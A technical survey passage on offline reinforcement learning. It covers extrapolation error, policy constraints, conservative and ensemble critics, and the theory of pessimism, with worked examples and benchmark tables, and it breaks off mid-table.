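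Earlier work found a similar failure in agents that continue to interact with the environment. Dyna-style agents train their critic on both real experience and transitions from a learned model. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020; first released as *Hallucinating Value*) proposed that learning suffers when the value estimates for real states move towards the estimates for simulated ones. A faulty model can predict a state that the agent can never visit, so real experience never corrects that state's value.

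They tested this in BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid with a single reward at the goal and a border that the agent cannot enter. They gave the agent a model whose only error was predicting that the agent could enter the border, and set all initial values to 1. Three of the five training methods updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states. With these methods, rewards soon stopped increasing, and the agent went towards the border instead of the goal. The other two methods used only the values of real states as targets, and both learned the task.

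Their proposed remedy runs the model backwards. It starts from a real state, predicts which earlier states and actions could have led there, and sets each target to the rewards along the way plus the real state's value. With models learned from data, it clearly outperformed standard Q-learning on two simple games, Catcher and Puddleworld, while the three methods that relied on simulated states did worse than Q-learning. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, most of the methods beat Q-learning. These results are weaker evidence than BorderWorld because backward rollouts also spread information about rewards faster.

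Both failures involve value estimates that training does not correct, but they have different causes. In BorderWorld, the problem states exist only in the faulty model, so a perfect model would remove them. The edge-of-reach states in the true-dynamics test were real, and the agent could have acted from them if the rollouts had been longer. The backward remedy would also avoid targets at simulated states in offline learning, but in a real state the policy might still choose an action that the dataset does not contain.

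### Longer rollouts and other causes

If short rollouts cause the overestimation, longer ones should reduce it without any pessimism. Ni and colleagues tested this with learned models, using a method called NEUBAY that has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed rollout length. NEUBAY stops a rollout when 100 learned models disagree by more than a threshold. Ni and colleagues set that threshold by ranking the models' disagreement on the dataset's own states and actions.

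When the threshold was set to the highest disagreement in the dataset, many rollouts lasted between 64 and 512 steps, and NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL datasets. Lowering the threshold to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles shortened the rollouts and reduced the average to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the critic greatly overestimated the policy's returns. The team had tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts, which may exaggerate the differences, but the collapse matches what Sims and colleagues found.

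Long rollouts reduce the weight on the critic's last estimate and let the critic train on states further from the dataset, but they need a model that stays accurate for the whole rollout. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best model-based method in the comparison averaged 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of modelling the robot's contacts with its surroundings.

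Recent work still treats rollout length as a compromise. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) attributes the drawback of short rollouts to bias that builds up over many value updates. This bias can build up even without edge-of-reach states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that offline methods often still depend on short rollouts or conservative critics.

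Sims and colleagues limit their conclusion to benchmarks like D4RL, where learned models are highly accurate over short rollouts. Elsewhere, model error and edge-of-reach states may both contribute. Studies of online MBPO show that the cause can vary widely. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that adding simulated data helped on the OpenAI Gym robot tasks but made performance much worse on those in the DeepMind Control Suite.

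*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced the failures on the second set to two faults in the model's training. One made rewards harder to learn, which led the critic to underestimate values, and the other made the predicted transitions too variable. Correcting both let the agent beat SAC, which uses no model, on five of seven tasks. Taking the minimum of several critics, as RAVL does, would have lowered the critic's underestimates further.

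## How do offline methods keep a policy away from the critic's errors?

Offline methods without a dynamics model avoid simulated states, but their policies can still choose actions that the critic overrates and the dataset does not contain. Researchers have tried keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, lowering the critic's estimates for other actions, lowering estimates where several critics disagree, and training the critic only on recorded actions.

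### Extrapolation error

The actor-critic target for a recorded transition, r + γQ(s′, a′), uses the current policy's action a′ in the next state s′. If the data has no record of a′ being taken in s′, the critic has to extrapolate from other records. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

Suppose every driver in a dataset brakes before a bend, which leads to a return of 5. The critic has never trained on accelerating there and estimates its value at 8, although the true value is −20. The policy learns to accelerate. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the preceding step becomes 7.92 instead of 4.95. No record shows a crash, so nothing in the data corrects the estimate.

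The critic's errors have causes besides missing data. If the environment is random, a few records of an action may misrepresent how often each outcome follows it. Training also gives every record the same weight, so the critic fits common actions in the data most closely, even if the current policy mostly chooses rare ones.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how these errors build up in Q-learning. Let ζ be the size of the critic's total error after k rounds of updates, and δ the error in fitting the latest targets. Then:

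ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ × (expected largest ζₖ₋₁ among the actions in s′)

Training reduces δ only for recorded actions. The last term covers every action, so one bad estimate for an unrecorded action in a state can spoil the estimates for recorded actions that lead to that state.

### Worse than the agent that collected the data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how much this matters by training pairs of DDPG agents on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted in the simulator and collected data. The other used the same algorithm but learned only from that data. They set up three versions of the experiment:

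- In the first, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the offline agent then learned from the complete record.
- In the second, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing record.
- In the third, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

The offline agent did much worse than the collecting agent in all three versions, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second version is the most informative because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents had the same data and algorithm. This gap is the tandem effect mentioned earlier. The collecting agent tried the actions it overrated and recorded the results, but the offline agent overrated different actions, which the collecting agent had no particular reason to try.

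Training on expert data did not help either. The offline agent soon chose actions that the expert never took, because the critic overrated them and the data contained no failures that could correct the critic's estimates.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found the same failure when they trained SAC on expert data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Returns were negative while the value estimates were enormous, and a larger dataset did not solve the problem. Ordinary methods often did well on data from a random policy, which takes all actions equally often and so leaves none out-of-distribution. The random data was of far lower quality, so the main cause of the failure was probably missing actions rather than poor data.

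The problem extends beyond robots with continuous actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on Atari video games, existing methods performed worse than the policy that had produced the data. The methods that did best also had stable value estimates.

### Keeping the policy near the data

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, limits the actions the policy can choose from. A generative model learns which actions are likely in the data for each state and proposes n of them. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, and the policy can exploit more of the critic's errors.

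A tabular version is guaranteed to converge to the best policy that uses only recorded transitions, provided the environment is deterministic and the data consists of whole trajectories. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The environment must be deterministic so that a single record shows exactly what an action does in a given state. In a random environment, a finite dataset may give the wrong probabilities for an action's outcomes, however long the algorithm searches it.

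BCQ matched or beat the agent that collected its data in all three experiments. It was also trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, and it did much better than this demonstrator. On clean expert data, plain imitation did best.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues object that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the proportions of actions in the data. Suppose that in some state, an action worth 1 makes up 90% of the records and an action worth 5 makes up the other 10%. A policy that reproduces these proportions earns 1.4 on average. If the policy may instead choose any action with enough records, it can always take the second and earn 5, without relying on the critic's estimate for any unfamiliar action.

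BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) limits which actions the policy takes but not how often it takes them. It compares a few actions sampled from the policy with a few from the data, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, and keeps the difference below 0.05. With small samples, this statistic roughly measures whether the policy stays within the region the data covers. Four or five samples worked slightly better than ten. On data from partly trained policies, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ, whose results were often close to plain imitation. Replacing the statistic with KL divergence, which also penalises differences in frequency, lowered returns on this data.

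Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a much simpler constraint can work. TD3+BC adds an imitation term (BC stands for behaviour cloning) to the actor's objective in TD3, so that the policy π maximises the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the records, where a is the recorded action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's estimates. If all estimates become ten times larger, λ becomes ten times smaller and the balance between the two terms stays the same.

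The constraint is soft, so a steep enough error in the critic can still pull the policy away from the recorded action. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the recorded action is 0 and the estimates average 100, which makes λ = 0.025. If the critic's estimate wrongly rises by 40 per unit of the action x, the actor maximises 0.025 × 40x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. A false slope of 80 would move the peak to x = 1.

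Over 15 D4RL datasets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for imitation alone. Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method, scored 975 but took more than three times as long to train. Removing the imitation term from TD3+BC ruined performance except on some of the datasets collected by a random policy. Changing the constant that scales the critic's term from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but values of 1 and 4 lowered the scores on some tasks.

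### Conservative Q-Learning

A constraint on the policy can leave the critic itself wrong. On expert data for Hopper, BEAR's critic rated the best of several random actions above the recorded ones. The gap widened during training, and performance eventually deteriorated. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who made this measurement, proposed to change the critic's training instead. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) gives the critic the loss

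α × (average Q for actions drawn from μ − average Q for recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The last term is the usual TD loss. The first lowers the estimates for actions drawn from a distribution μ and raises those for recorded actions, with a weight of α. In the main version, μ favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their current estimates. The average over μ is then replaceable by a smooth version of the maximum, which gives

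α × average of (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q for the recorded action) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

where the sum runs over all actions in the state. Whichever action the critic currently rates highest gets the strongest push downwards.

If a table stores the values, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let d(a|s) be the share of records in state s that contain action a. Setting the derivative of the first loss with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives

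α(μ(a|s) − d(a|s)) + d(a|s)(Q(s, a) − target) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, a) = target − α(μ(a|s)/d(a|s) − 1)

The fixed point is the table of values that satisfies this equation in every state when the targets are calculated from that same table.

Suppose that a state has two actions, that one of them appears in 1% of the records, and that the policy takes it 50% of the time. Let μ equal the policy. The adjustments are then:

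| Action | Share of the data | Share of the policy | Change to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% | 50% | −49α |
| Common | 99% | 50% | +0.495α |

The penalty on the rare action is α(0.50/0.01 − 1) = 49α, while the common action's value rises slightly. The average value falls by 24.25α when weighted by the policy's choices, but does not change when weighted by the data. If the policy took the rare action 2% of the time instead of 50%, its penalty would be α.

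*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the average reduction as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between policy and data, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence depends only on how often the policy and the data choose each action, so the rare action gets the same penalty whether or not the critic overrates it. Bootstrapping also adds up the reductions over future steps. If every state had these proportions and γ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would be 2,425α too low.

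An action with no records has d = 0, so the squared term disappears. In a table, the action's estimate would then fall without limit. A neural network shares weights between actions, which ties the action's estimate to those of recorded actions, but the formula no longer gives the size of the penalty.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that the estimate for a recorded state and action never exceeds its true value if α is large enough and the loss omits the part that raises the values of recorded actions. Including that part weakens the guarantee to cover only the average over the policy's actions in each recorded state, so individual estimates can be too high, as with the common action above.

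The second result assumes that μ equals the policy and that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. If the rewards and transitions are known exactly, any positive α is enough. With a finite dataset, α must be large enough to offset sampling error, and the required value falls as the dataset grows. When the policy matches the data exactly, the penalty is zero and cannot offset any sampling error.

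The policy keeps changing during training, and the bound holds only if it changes slowly compared with the critic, so the team gave the policy a lower learning rate. They extended the bound from tables to linear functions and to a simplified theory of neural networks, but left ordinary deep networks to future work.

They therefore checked the bound by experiment. The table shows the average value that each method predicted for its policy minus the return that the policy actually earned on Hopper, so a negative number is an underestimate:

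| Method | Medium-expert | Mixed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without raising recorded actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) underestimated the policy's value on all three datasets, as the theory predicts for simpler function classes. The underestimate was much smaller when CQL also raised its value estimates for the actions recorded in the data. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, which works well online, led to errors in the trillions.

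CQL's returns depend on implementation details as well as its loss. Its code trains the actor by imitation at first, uses a different network and, when evaluating the policy, picks the best of several sampled actions. When Fujimoto and Gu removed such additions, performance dropped sharply on many datasets. CQL also took over four hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC on the same hardware.

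### Lower bounds from many critics

Ensembles can still work, even though 20 critics failed in that table. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) raised the number of critics in SAC from two to N and changed nothing else. Both the target and the actor use the lowest of the N estimates. On the medium Hopper data, plain SAC scored 0.8 and this method, SAC-N, scored 100.3, but it needed 500 critics.

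As in RAVL, taking the minimum of the critics' estimates lowers them most where the critics have not trained, in this case at unrecorded actions. If the estimates for an action are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of N is on average about m − cσ, where c grows with N. The minimum is therefore a lower confidence bound, an estimate reduced in proportion to its uncertainty. An and colleagues confirmed that random actions got a larger penalty than recorded ones throughout training with ten critics on HalfCheetah.

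Extra critics strengthen the penalty slowly. Going from ten critics to 500 only doubles c, from about 1.5 to about 3.0. The team found a more specific reason why Hopper needs so many. The critics' estimates often slope in the same direction around a recorded action, so the critics also agree about nearby actions that are missing from the data.

For example, suppose two critics give a recorded action the same value, and both estimates rise by 3 per unit in some direction. At a distance of 0.1, the minimum of the two is 0.3 higher, so the actor moves that way without penalty. If one estimate rises by 3 per unit and the other falls by 3, the minimum at the same distance is 0.3 lower, and the actor gains nothing by moving.

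EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similar slopes. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients at recorded actions. With this term, the Hopper tasks needed fewer than 50 critics instead of 200 to 500. These are the average scores over 18 D4RL datasets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC, two critics | 16.2 |
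| Imitation | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

EDAC trained faster than CQL and needed only slightly more memory. Its policies also chose a wider range of actions, because EDAC penalises an unfamiliar action only if the critics disagree about its value. The wider range is an advantage only when the value they agree on is accurate.

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced PBRL, which also bases its pessimism on uncertainty. Unlike SAC-N and EDAC, PBRL samples out-of-distribution actions during training, so the critics' uncertainty about those actions directly affects learning. It is closely related to an algorithm with proven guarantees for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

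### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), keeps value estimates for unrecorded actions out of its critic's targets. It trains Q towards r + γV(s′), where a separate network estimates V from the recorded actions alone.

If V were simply the average value of the recorded actions, IQL would only evaluate the policy that collected the data. It instead uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss for V is

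|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Values above V therefore get a weight of τ and values below it a weight of 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

Suppose that half the records for a state contain an action worth 10 and half contain an action worth 0. For τ = 0.7, IQL's loss is smallest when 0.7 × (10 − V) = 0.3 × V, so V = 7. If only a tenth of the records contain the better action, V is about 2.1, and raising τ to 0.9 increases it to 5. IQL therefore gives a good action less influence when it is rare, even if its estimated value is exact.

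A high τ brings back some of the bias from choosing the highest estimate, because V then gives more weight to recorded actions that the critic overrates. The bias is limited to actions in the data, for which training keeps supplying real rewards and next states. Bootstrapping still lets IQL combine the good parts of different trajectories. If one trajectory reaches a state by a good action and another leaves it by a good action, the policy can take both.

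The policy is trained by weighted imitation, with each recorded action given a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), as described in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025). With β = 0.3, an action worth 10 counts about 20 times as much as one worth 0 in the same state. The paper notes that a TD3+BC-style objective can train the policy instead. The actor then follows the critic's gradient again and can move towards unrecorded actions, although the critic's targets still exclude them.

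### Penalties for uncertain models

Methods that learn a dynamics model can build pessimism into the simulation. MOPO trains several models and subtracts a multiple of their uncertainty from the predicted reward. If the predicted reward is 1, the uncertainty 0.3 and the multiplier 2, the agent trains on a reward of 0.4. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a low reward once its models disagree by more than a threshold.

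COMBO applies CQL's idea to the simulation. It lowers the critic's estimates for simulated states and actions and raises them for recorded ones, so it needs no measure of uncertainty. This matters because the tests with true dynamics showed that a critic can fail even when the model has no errors to penalise.

### The families on one benchmark

*UNIQ* (2026), a paper on adjusting the degree of conservatism, lists scores for the main methods on nine of the D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They all come from CORL, a shared collection of implementations, which makes them easier to compare than scores from separate papers. Averaged over the three robots, they are:

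| Method | Approach | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the data | 53.0 | 29.1 | 69.1 | 50.4 |
| TD3+BC | Policy constraint | 63.7 | 64.9 | 100.7 | 76.4 |
| CQL | Conservative values | 62.3 | 71.1 | 101.5 | 78.3 |
| IQL | Recorded actions only | 65.6 | 74.7 | 104.6 | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | Many critics | 65.5 | 80.0 | 105.1 | 83.5 |
| ReBRAC | Policy constraint | 84.0 | 76.8 | 108.4 | 89.7 |
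| EDAC | Many critics | 87.6 | 83.0 | 108.3 | 92.9 |

Every method is far better than imitation. When the data includes expert behaviour, the methods are within eight points of each other. They differ most on the medium data, where a policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour to score well.

The choice of family explains only part of the ranking. ReBRAC uses the same imitation term as TD3+BC within an older framework for keeping a policy near the data, and it scores 13 points higher. SAC-N and EDAC are nine points apart, mostly because SAC-N scored 40.8 on the medium Hopper data. It scored 100.3 there in An and colleagues' own tests, so the implementation or its settings account for almost 60 points.

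Sims and colleagues give an average of 96.7 for the model-based method MOBILE on these datasets. That is higher than any average in the table, but it comes from different experiments.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. An and colleagues also tested methods on a simulated robot hand, using data from 25 human demonstrations per task. EDAC scored 52.1 at turning a pen, compared with 25.8 for imitation and 9.5 for SAC-N. Almost every method scored close to zero at hammering a nail or moving a ball. In a medium-sized maze, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues' CQL scored 61, while imitation, SAC and BEAR all scored 0.

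Average scores also hide how unreliable the policies are. Fujimoto and Gu found that policies from every offline method they tested varied widely between episodes, and that scores changed a lot over the last few evaluations of training. TD3 trained online did not have this problem. If a policy performs badly, a team training online can go back to an earlier version, but a team with only a fixed dataset has to choose a version without testing any of them. It also has to choose settings such as α, N and τ without testing, whereas researchers usually choose them by running policies in the simulator.

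### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly refines and combines these methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implements EDAC, CQL, TD3+BC, IQL and ReBRAC in one library. Its version of CQL uses SAC-N's policy update, so it combines a conservative loss with an ensemble. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it as a drawback that SAC-N often needs a large number of critics. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and four later extensions of CQL.

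Several of these projects try to make the critic less pessimistic. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the critic's target that grows with the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The method also moves the target part of the way towards the critic's current estimate for the policy's action. This smooths sudden jumps up or down, but if the current estimate is already too high, only the distance penalty pushes it down. The paper reports higher scores on D4RL than earlier methods.

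Other researchers keep an existing critic and improve the policy. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses IQL's critic, typically with τ = 0.7, to guide a flow policy. This is a generative model that turns random noise into an action in one step. It can represent several separate groups of good actions, whereas a simpler policy may average two groups and choose an action between them that does not appear in the data.

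*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared IQL, CQL and TD3+BC without tuning their default settings, which is closer to the situation of a team that cannot test its policies. The agents had to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. IQL was the most robust across environments. CQL generally matched IQL and was clearly better in two environments, and TD3+BC generally scored lower than both.

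## When is pessimism justified, and what does it cost?

Pessimism steers a policy towards actions that the data covers well. This is worthwhile when the data includes good behaviour, but it can make the agent miss a good action that the data barely covers.

### What pessimism removes

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss from acting on estimated values into three parts. For a single decision, the loss is the true value of the best action minus that of the chosen one. Since each true value equals the estimate minus its error,

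loss = error(chosen) − error(best) + [estimate(best) − estimate(chosen)]

If the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, the bracket is never positive. The best action's error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, because the data doesn't affect which action is best. But even then the chosen action's error doesn't average zero, because picking the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated (the optimizer's curse). Jin and colleagues call the part from the chosen action's error spurious correlation and the part from the best action's error intrinsic uncertainty.

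Pessimism subtracts a penalty b from each estimate. If b is at least as large as the error for every action, then for the chosen action c and any other action i,

true(c) ≥ estimate(c) − b(c) ≥ estimate(i) − b(i) ≥ true(i) − 2b(i)

Taking i to be the best action shows that the loss is at most 2b(best). Uncertainty about the other actions no longer matters.

The same argument works over many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If that path has ten steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 0.1, the loss is at most 2. If the data barely covers one of those steps and its penalty is 3, the bound rises to 7.8. A gap in the data away from this path does not change the bound.

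Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require the data to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that pessimism relaxes this requirement, so that the learned policy can compete with any single policy the data covers well. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues similarly proved in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) that, in certain settings, conservative updates find approximately the best policy within the region the data covers.

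These guarantees need a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in every state and action at once. Jin and colleagues construct one for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, if we measure the loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Nobody has a penalty with the same guarantee for ordinary neural-network critics.

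### A bandit with 100 arms

A bandit is a problem with a single decision, whose options researchers call arms. Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.6, and the data contains 1,000 samples of it. Each of the other 99 arms has an average reward of 0.5 and one sample. Every sample has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The good arm's estimate is close to 0.6, with a standard error of 0.03. The highest of the other 99 estimates is about 3.0 on average, so the greedy rule almost always picks an arm whose estimate is high by chance. The actual reward from that arm averages only 0.5.

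Subtracting 3.9/√n from each arm's estimate, where n is the number of samples from that arm, covers the errors of all 100 arms with a probability of at least 95%. The good arm's score drops by 0.12 to about 0.48, while the luckiest of the others drops by 3.9 to about −0.9. Choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound selects the good arm 99.5% of the time.

The result reverses if the sample counts are swapped, so that the arm worth 0.6 has one sample and the other 99 have 1,000 each. The table shows each rule's chance of choosing the best arm, including an optimistic rule that adds 3.9/√n instead of subtracting it.

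| Rule | Best arm has 1,000 samples, others one | Best arm has one sample, others 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 51% |
| Lower confidence bound | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 99.99% |

Pessimism loses only 0.1 in the reversed case, but it would miss the rare arm almost as often if that arm were worth 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in general, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. The guarantee still holds, but it limits the loss only to twice the best arm's penalty, which is now 7.8 and too large to rule out any possible loss.

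An agent that can adapt after deployment can try uncertain actions instead of always avoiding them. Ni and colleagues built a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls, in which the data covered only one arm, which pays 0.5. With a large enough penalty, the agent always stayed with that arm. Without a penalty, an agent trained on a range of plausible values for the unseen arm tried it briefly and then committed to whichever arm looked better.

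Suppose an agent has 100 pulls and a known arm that pays 0.5 per pull. It tries an unseen arm for ten pulls, then commits to the better of the two. If the unseen arm pays 0.2, the agent loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 compared with using only the known arm. If it pays 0.9, the agent gains 100 × 0.4 = 40. Pessimism is easier to defend if a single bad pull can wreck the robot.

### Why no rule is best everywhere

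*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2021) analyses rules that add α/√n to each arm's average, where n is the number of samples from that arm. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy and a positive α is optimistic. The paper proves that, for fixed sample counts, every such rule with a moderate α is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that its worst-case loss is nearly as small as any rule can guarantee. The arm with the fewest samples could be the best or the worst, and no rule can judge it correctly in both cases.

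This does not contradict the result of Jin and colleagues, which uses a different measure. They consider the worst case of the loss divided by the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can come close to the best achievable loss on every individual problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another minimax-optimal rule. Their proof uses two arms with widely separated values, where both rules' losses become tiny as the amount of data grows, so a huge ratio need not mean a large loss.

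There are still two arguments for pessimism. The first is how often it beats optimism. Suppose m of k arms, chosen at random, have many samples and the others have one each. The team's upper bound on the loss is lower for optimism than for pessimism only if every heavily sampled arm is worse than every other arm. With ten arms and m = 5, this happens in one of 252 cases. In simulations, each rule won half the time with two arms, and pessimism won on nearly all problems as the number of arms grew.

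Real datasets are rarely random in this way. If people recorded them while trying to do the task well, good actions are probably over-represented, which strengthens the case for pessimism. The case is weaker if those people were bad at the task.

The other argument compares each rule's loss with how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value, even for someone who knows which arm is best. By this criterion, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. However, the criterion gives little weight to problems where the best arm has few samples, which is where pessimism fails. It explains when pessimism works, but a designer who expects few samples of the best arm has no reason to adopt the criterion.

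### Setting the size of the penalty

A penalty strong enough for one dataset can be too strong for another. The table compares the first bandit with a choice between two arms, one worth 0.6 and sampled 100 times, the other worth 0.5 and sampled 10,000 times. The penalty is the number in the first column divided by √n.

| Penalty strength | Finds the best of 100 arms | Finds the better of two arms |
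|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 0% | 54% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 5% |
| 3.9 | 99.5% | 0.6% |

In the two-arm problem, both arms have plenty of data and the greedy rule usually picks the better arm. A strong penalty instead favours the worse arm because its value is more certain.

Ni and colleagues varied the penalty in NEUBAY, which normally has none. These are the average scores:

| Penalty strength | D4RL robots (12 datasets) | NeoRL robots (9) | Robot hand (3) | AntMaze (4) |
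|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The averages combine results that varied widely between datasets. On the medium Hopper data, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The other settings were tuned without a penalty, which favours the results without one.

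NEUBAY's results across all 33 datasets broadly fit the theory. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 that covered a narrow range of fairly good behaviour. Pessimistic methods have the advantage on such narrow data.

Choosing the penalty's strength without interacting with the environment is hard. Even for linear environments, the formula of Jin and colleagues contains a constant that their theorem does not specify. The critic's estimates don't help, because a weaker penalty always gives a higher estimate in the bandit, so choosing the setting with the highest estimate would remove the penalty. Researchers usually tune such settings in the simulator, so a team without one will probably get lower scores than the published ones.

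Many methods use disagreement between critics as the penalty, which fails when the critics share an error. Suppose ten critics value an unfamiliar action at 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its true value is 3. The penalty would have to be 25 standard deviations to cover the error. A penalty that large would also subtract 5 from a correct estimate on which the critics disagreed by the same amount.

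Larger ensembles can still help. When Ni and colleagues cut their ensemble of dynamics models from 100 to 20 and then to 5, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 71.6 and then to 65.9. However, the experiment did not measure the errors the models had in common.

How a penalty is distributed can matter more than its size. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) trained networks to copy deliberately low values for a simulated two-jointed arm. The arm had to reach a central target from four shoulder positions, each a quarter turn apart. They then tested it at other positions around the circle. The highest possible return was about 1.

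With underestimates of up to 1, performance at the four training positions was perfect whether or not the underestimates were the same at all four. The test return, however, was 0.99 when they were the same and 0.68 when they differed. Even underestimates of up to 10 did no harm if they were the same at all four positions.

Pessimism can easily be uneven, because an offline dataset may cover one position better than another. To address this, researchers trained the policy to give the same output for rotated versions of a state. With mixed-quality data from one position, this raised IQL's test return from 0.34 to 0.96, compared with 0.68 for adding rotated copies to the training data. The method requires designers to know the symmetry in advance, and the evidence comes from one simulated task.

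### Recovering when online training resumes

Many teams want to train a policy offline and then improve it through new interaction. Values that are far too low may do little harm offline if they still rank the actions correctly. But they can do harm once the agent collects real returns, because an action with an accurate estimate may then look better than one whose estimate is still too low.

Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 8, but the critic values it at 2. The agent tries another action worth 4, and the new data raises that action's estimate to 4. The policy switches to the worse action and has to relearn the better one.

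*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) reports this pattern in Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). On a robot task that involved picking up an object, the success rate dropped when online training began, then recovered as the critic's estimates rose to the scale of the true returns.

Their method, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops CQL from lowering an estimate once it falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. It replaces the first average in CQL's penalty, so that the penalty becomes

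average of max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) for the policy's actions − average Q for recorded actions

V_ref can be estimated from the recorded returns without bootstrapping. In the example, if the reference policy is worth 5, the estimate for the good action stays at about 5, and the action worth 4 no longer replaces it. An action worth 6 still could, so how much the correction helps depends on how good the reference policy is.

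The team compared methods on 11 tasks involving mazes, a kitchen robot, a robot hand and object manipulation. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, on a scale from 0 (no shortfall) to 1 (the worst possible).

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
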